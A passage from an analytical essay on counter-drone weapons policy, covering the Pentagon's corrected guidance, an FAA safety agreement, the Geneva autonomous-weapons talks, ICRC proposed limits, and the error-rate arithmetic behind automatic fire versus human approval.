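Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The other changes are mostly administrative. Completed legal reviews now go through Task Force 401's legal adviser, and the corrected version omits a line about which lawyer would help coordinate fielding reviews.

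Published accounts of the two versions mention no equivalent record of the risk an official accepts by approving a system. This could push cautious officials toward approval. An official who refuses has to justify a specific decision to the task force, while the harm from a poor approval may not appear until months later, when the weapon fires at the wrong object. Requiring a written estimate of both risks would correct this and add little delay.

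### The agreement on civilian safety

On 9 November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone systems. The FAA will assess the danger each proposed system poses to aircraft, supply any data showing unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it still considers the precautions inadequate, it can restrict the airspace (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

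The announcement does not say that the FAA can veto a weapon. The FAA's stated remedy is to close the airspace, as it did after the first laser firing near El Paso. The assessment should now come before the first shot, which is an improvement. *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a similar aim in April's agreement on lasers at the border, which allowed their use under conditions approved in advance so that the FAA would need fewer emergency closures.

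The departments have not released the text. Liam McKenna, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, said anyone who wants it must file a freedom-of-information request. He also said the reviews would eventually lead to a shared list of approved technologies. Such a list would help police forces avoid untested equipment, but it should name the software version as well as the product. Otherwise a detector could stay on the list after an update that made it worse.

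The FAA's assessment covers aircraft, including their electronics and navigation, so a system could pass it and still shoot down many balloons or friendly drones. There are probably many harmless targets. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024 and that thousands fly on any given day, mostly legally. It also cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes that damaged sites with American equipment during the war with Iran. A firing rule written for those sites would be far too permissive for an American suburb.

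Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads Task Force 401, told officials buying counter-drone equipment that it was easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat" and urged them to begin by asking what they needed protection from. In statistical terms, the answer is an estimate of the base rate of threats, which anyone approving a weapon needs in order to judge how often its alarms will be right.

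### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Government experts have two years to write the rules, and the states left open whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposed binding rules.

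Definitions have been one of the main obstacles, according to Just Security. A working draft from May 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That description makes no exception for defence, and a target can be an object, so it would include a turret that fires at drones by itself. A government could still argue that a gun used only against uncrewed aircraft isn't "lethal", but this would be a weak basis for an exemption because the bullets can kill people on the ground and the software can mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

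Such a turret would not be illegal just because it fits the description. Under the draft, states should not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but they may use others with restrictions. The experts' 2023 report had already accepted that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A turret defending a base against Shaheds could probably operate within such limits. The harder question for the negotiators is how much freedom each government will have to decide when a limit is necessary.

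### The limits proposed by the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, called for binding rules on autonomous weapons in *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). It would prohibit those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it proposes limits on the types of target, the place, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which they operate. People would also have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to switch them off in time.

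These limits suit defences against purpose-built military drones much better than defences against commercial ones. The ICRC suggests allowing only targets that are military by nature. A Shahed qualifies because it has no civilian use. A commercial quadcopter becomes a military target only through its use, which a classifier cannot determine by recognising the model. Automatic fire at small commercial drones would therefore be hard to reconcile with the proposal, even if the classifier never confused a drone with a bird.

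Another suggested limit is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Applied strictly, this would rule out automatic fire over Kyiv, where wreckage and bullets that miss land in the city. A Ukrainian commander could argue that letting the drone through would probably hurt more civilians. That argument is strong if the drone is armed and no other weapon can stop it, but weak if the drone is a Gerbera that might fall in a field.

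Limiting how long automatic fire is switched on can prevent more errors than a good supervisor can. In the earlier base-rate example, the classifier raised about 20 false alarms on the quiet day, which would come to about 7,300 over a year of such days. If a turret fires at every alarm unless its supervisor intervenes, and the supervisor stops 90% of the wrong shots, about 730 wrong shots a year remain. If the crew also switches on automatic fire for only 1% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day, about 7 remain. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly through the day and that the crew can predict when it will need automatic fire, which depends on early warning.

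The ICRC's demand for predictability is the hardest to assess. Developers can test a classifier under known conditions, but they cannot list in advance every background or altered input that will make it fail. If that makes a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover nearly every system that uses a neural network to choose targets. Under a more workable reading, the limits on place, time and target would have to keep the consequences of a mistake predictable, even if developers could not predict the mistake itself.

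### Four positions and the accuracy claims behind them

Part of the disagreement is about facts, but part is about how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, and suppose a wrong shot does k times as much harm as a missed attacker. If every shot hits, firing at an alarm does less expected harm than holding fire when

p > k / (k + 1)

If a wrong shot and a missed attacker are equally harmful, an alarm must be more than 50% likely to be right to justify firing. If a wrong shot is nine times as harmful, the alarm must be more than 90% likely to be right. On the quiet day, when 19% of alarms were correct, automatic fire would make sense only if a missed attacker did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong shot. During the mass attack, it would make sense unless a wrong shot did at least about 240 times as much harm as a missed attacker.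 People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree about whether to allow automatic fire, especially if one assumes a wrong shot would hit a balloon and another assumes it would hit an airliner.

**Automatic fire for defence.** Supporters argue that people are too slow to respond to some attacks and that machines can be more accurate. The U.S. government said in a 2018 paper that automated functions can help weapons hit military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Bondar and Mande add that waiting is harmful because Russia is learning from using autonomous weapons in combat. Their evidence is less clear than their argument, because they say both that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on an individual platform. Their examples are also mostly attack drones.

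The claim that software is more accurate covers both aiming and choosing what to shoot. Software seems to aim at a fast drone better than a gunner can, and Ukraine's results with turrets support that. To justify firing without a human decision, it would also have to choose the right object at least as reliably as a person with the same information, and no published comparison shows this for a counter-drone system. The argument that a human decision takes too long is strongest when the drone is detected late, and much weaker when a distant radar gives the crew a minute to decide.

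Some people accept automatic fire in principle but think the technology is not ready. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run them. He gave no error rates. His claim also concerned general-purpose models like Claude, so it is poor evidence about a small classifier trained only to recognise drones, which needs its own tests.

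The ICRC and the exemption in Directive 3000.09 both allow a weapon to fire at objects by itself while a person supervises it, although the ICRC wants tighter limits. This approach depends on the classifier making few errors within those limits and the supervisor stopping most of them. A low error rate is plausible where few friendly aircraft fly and the developers have tested the system at that site. There is much less evidence that supervisors can stop most errors, as the loss of the Tornado showed. Limits that don't rely on a quick human reaction, such as a blocked firing sector or an automatic time-out, are therefore more dependable than supervision alone.

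Task Force 401 leaves the decision to engage to people, at least for now. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand gives a moral reason: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Senator Ruben Gallego fears that removing people from the decision would make it easier to kill, and therefore to go to war. Neither argument depends on error rates, so both would still apply if the classifier were perfect. Both are weaker when the target is an uncrewed drone, unless the software has mistaken a crewed aircraft for one.

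The practical case for human approval depends on accuracy, because the operator has to catch the software's errors. Operators are most likely to do so when they have different information from the software, such as a clear image, a list of friendly flights or a phone line to the agency that might own the drone. If they see only the software's label, approval adds delay but little protection. Approval can also fail when the operator has wrong information, as happened aboard the Gettysburg.

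About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a binding treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They doubt that such weapons can distinguish civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and they ask who would be accountable for a mistake. Wareham objects that Directive 3000.09 is "not a policy of self-restraint" and does nothing to stop the weapons from spreading.

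The claim about distinguishing targets is strongest for weapons aimed at people. A Shahed's shape and flight path are much easier to recognise than a person's intentions, so evidence against automatic fire at people does not by itself justify a ban on automatic fire at Shaheds. But unfamiliar conditions and decoys still cause errors in identifying drones, and the software would also have to judge whether stopping a probable decoy was worth the danger from falling wreckage. No published test of a counter-drone system measures that judgement.

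A treaty could also make the ICRC's limits binding and still allow some automatic defence. It would be hard to enforce, because an inspector could not tell by looking at a turret whether its software waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator objects. Protected records of every target, approval and shot would help, and would also provide the error rates missing from the debate, but governments would have to agree to let outsiders read them.
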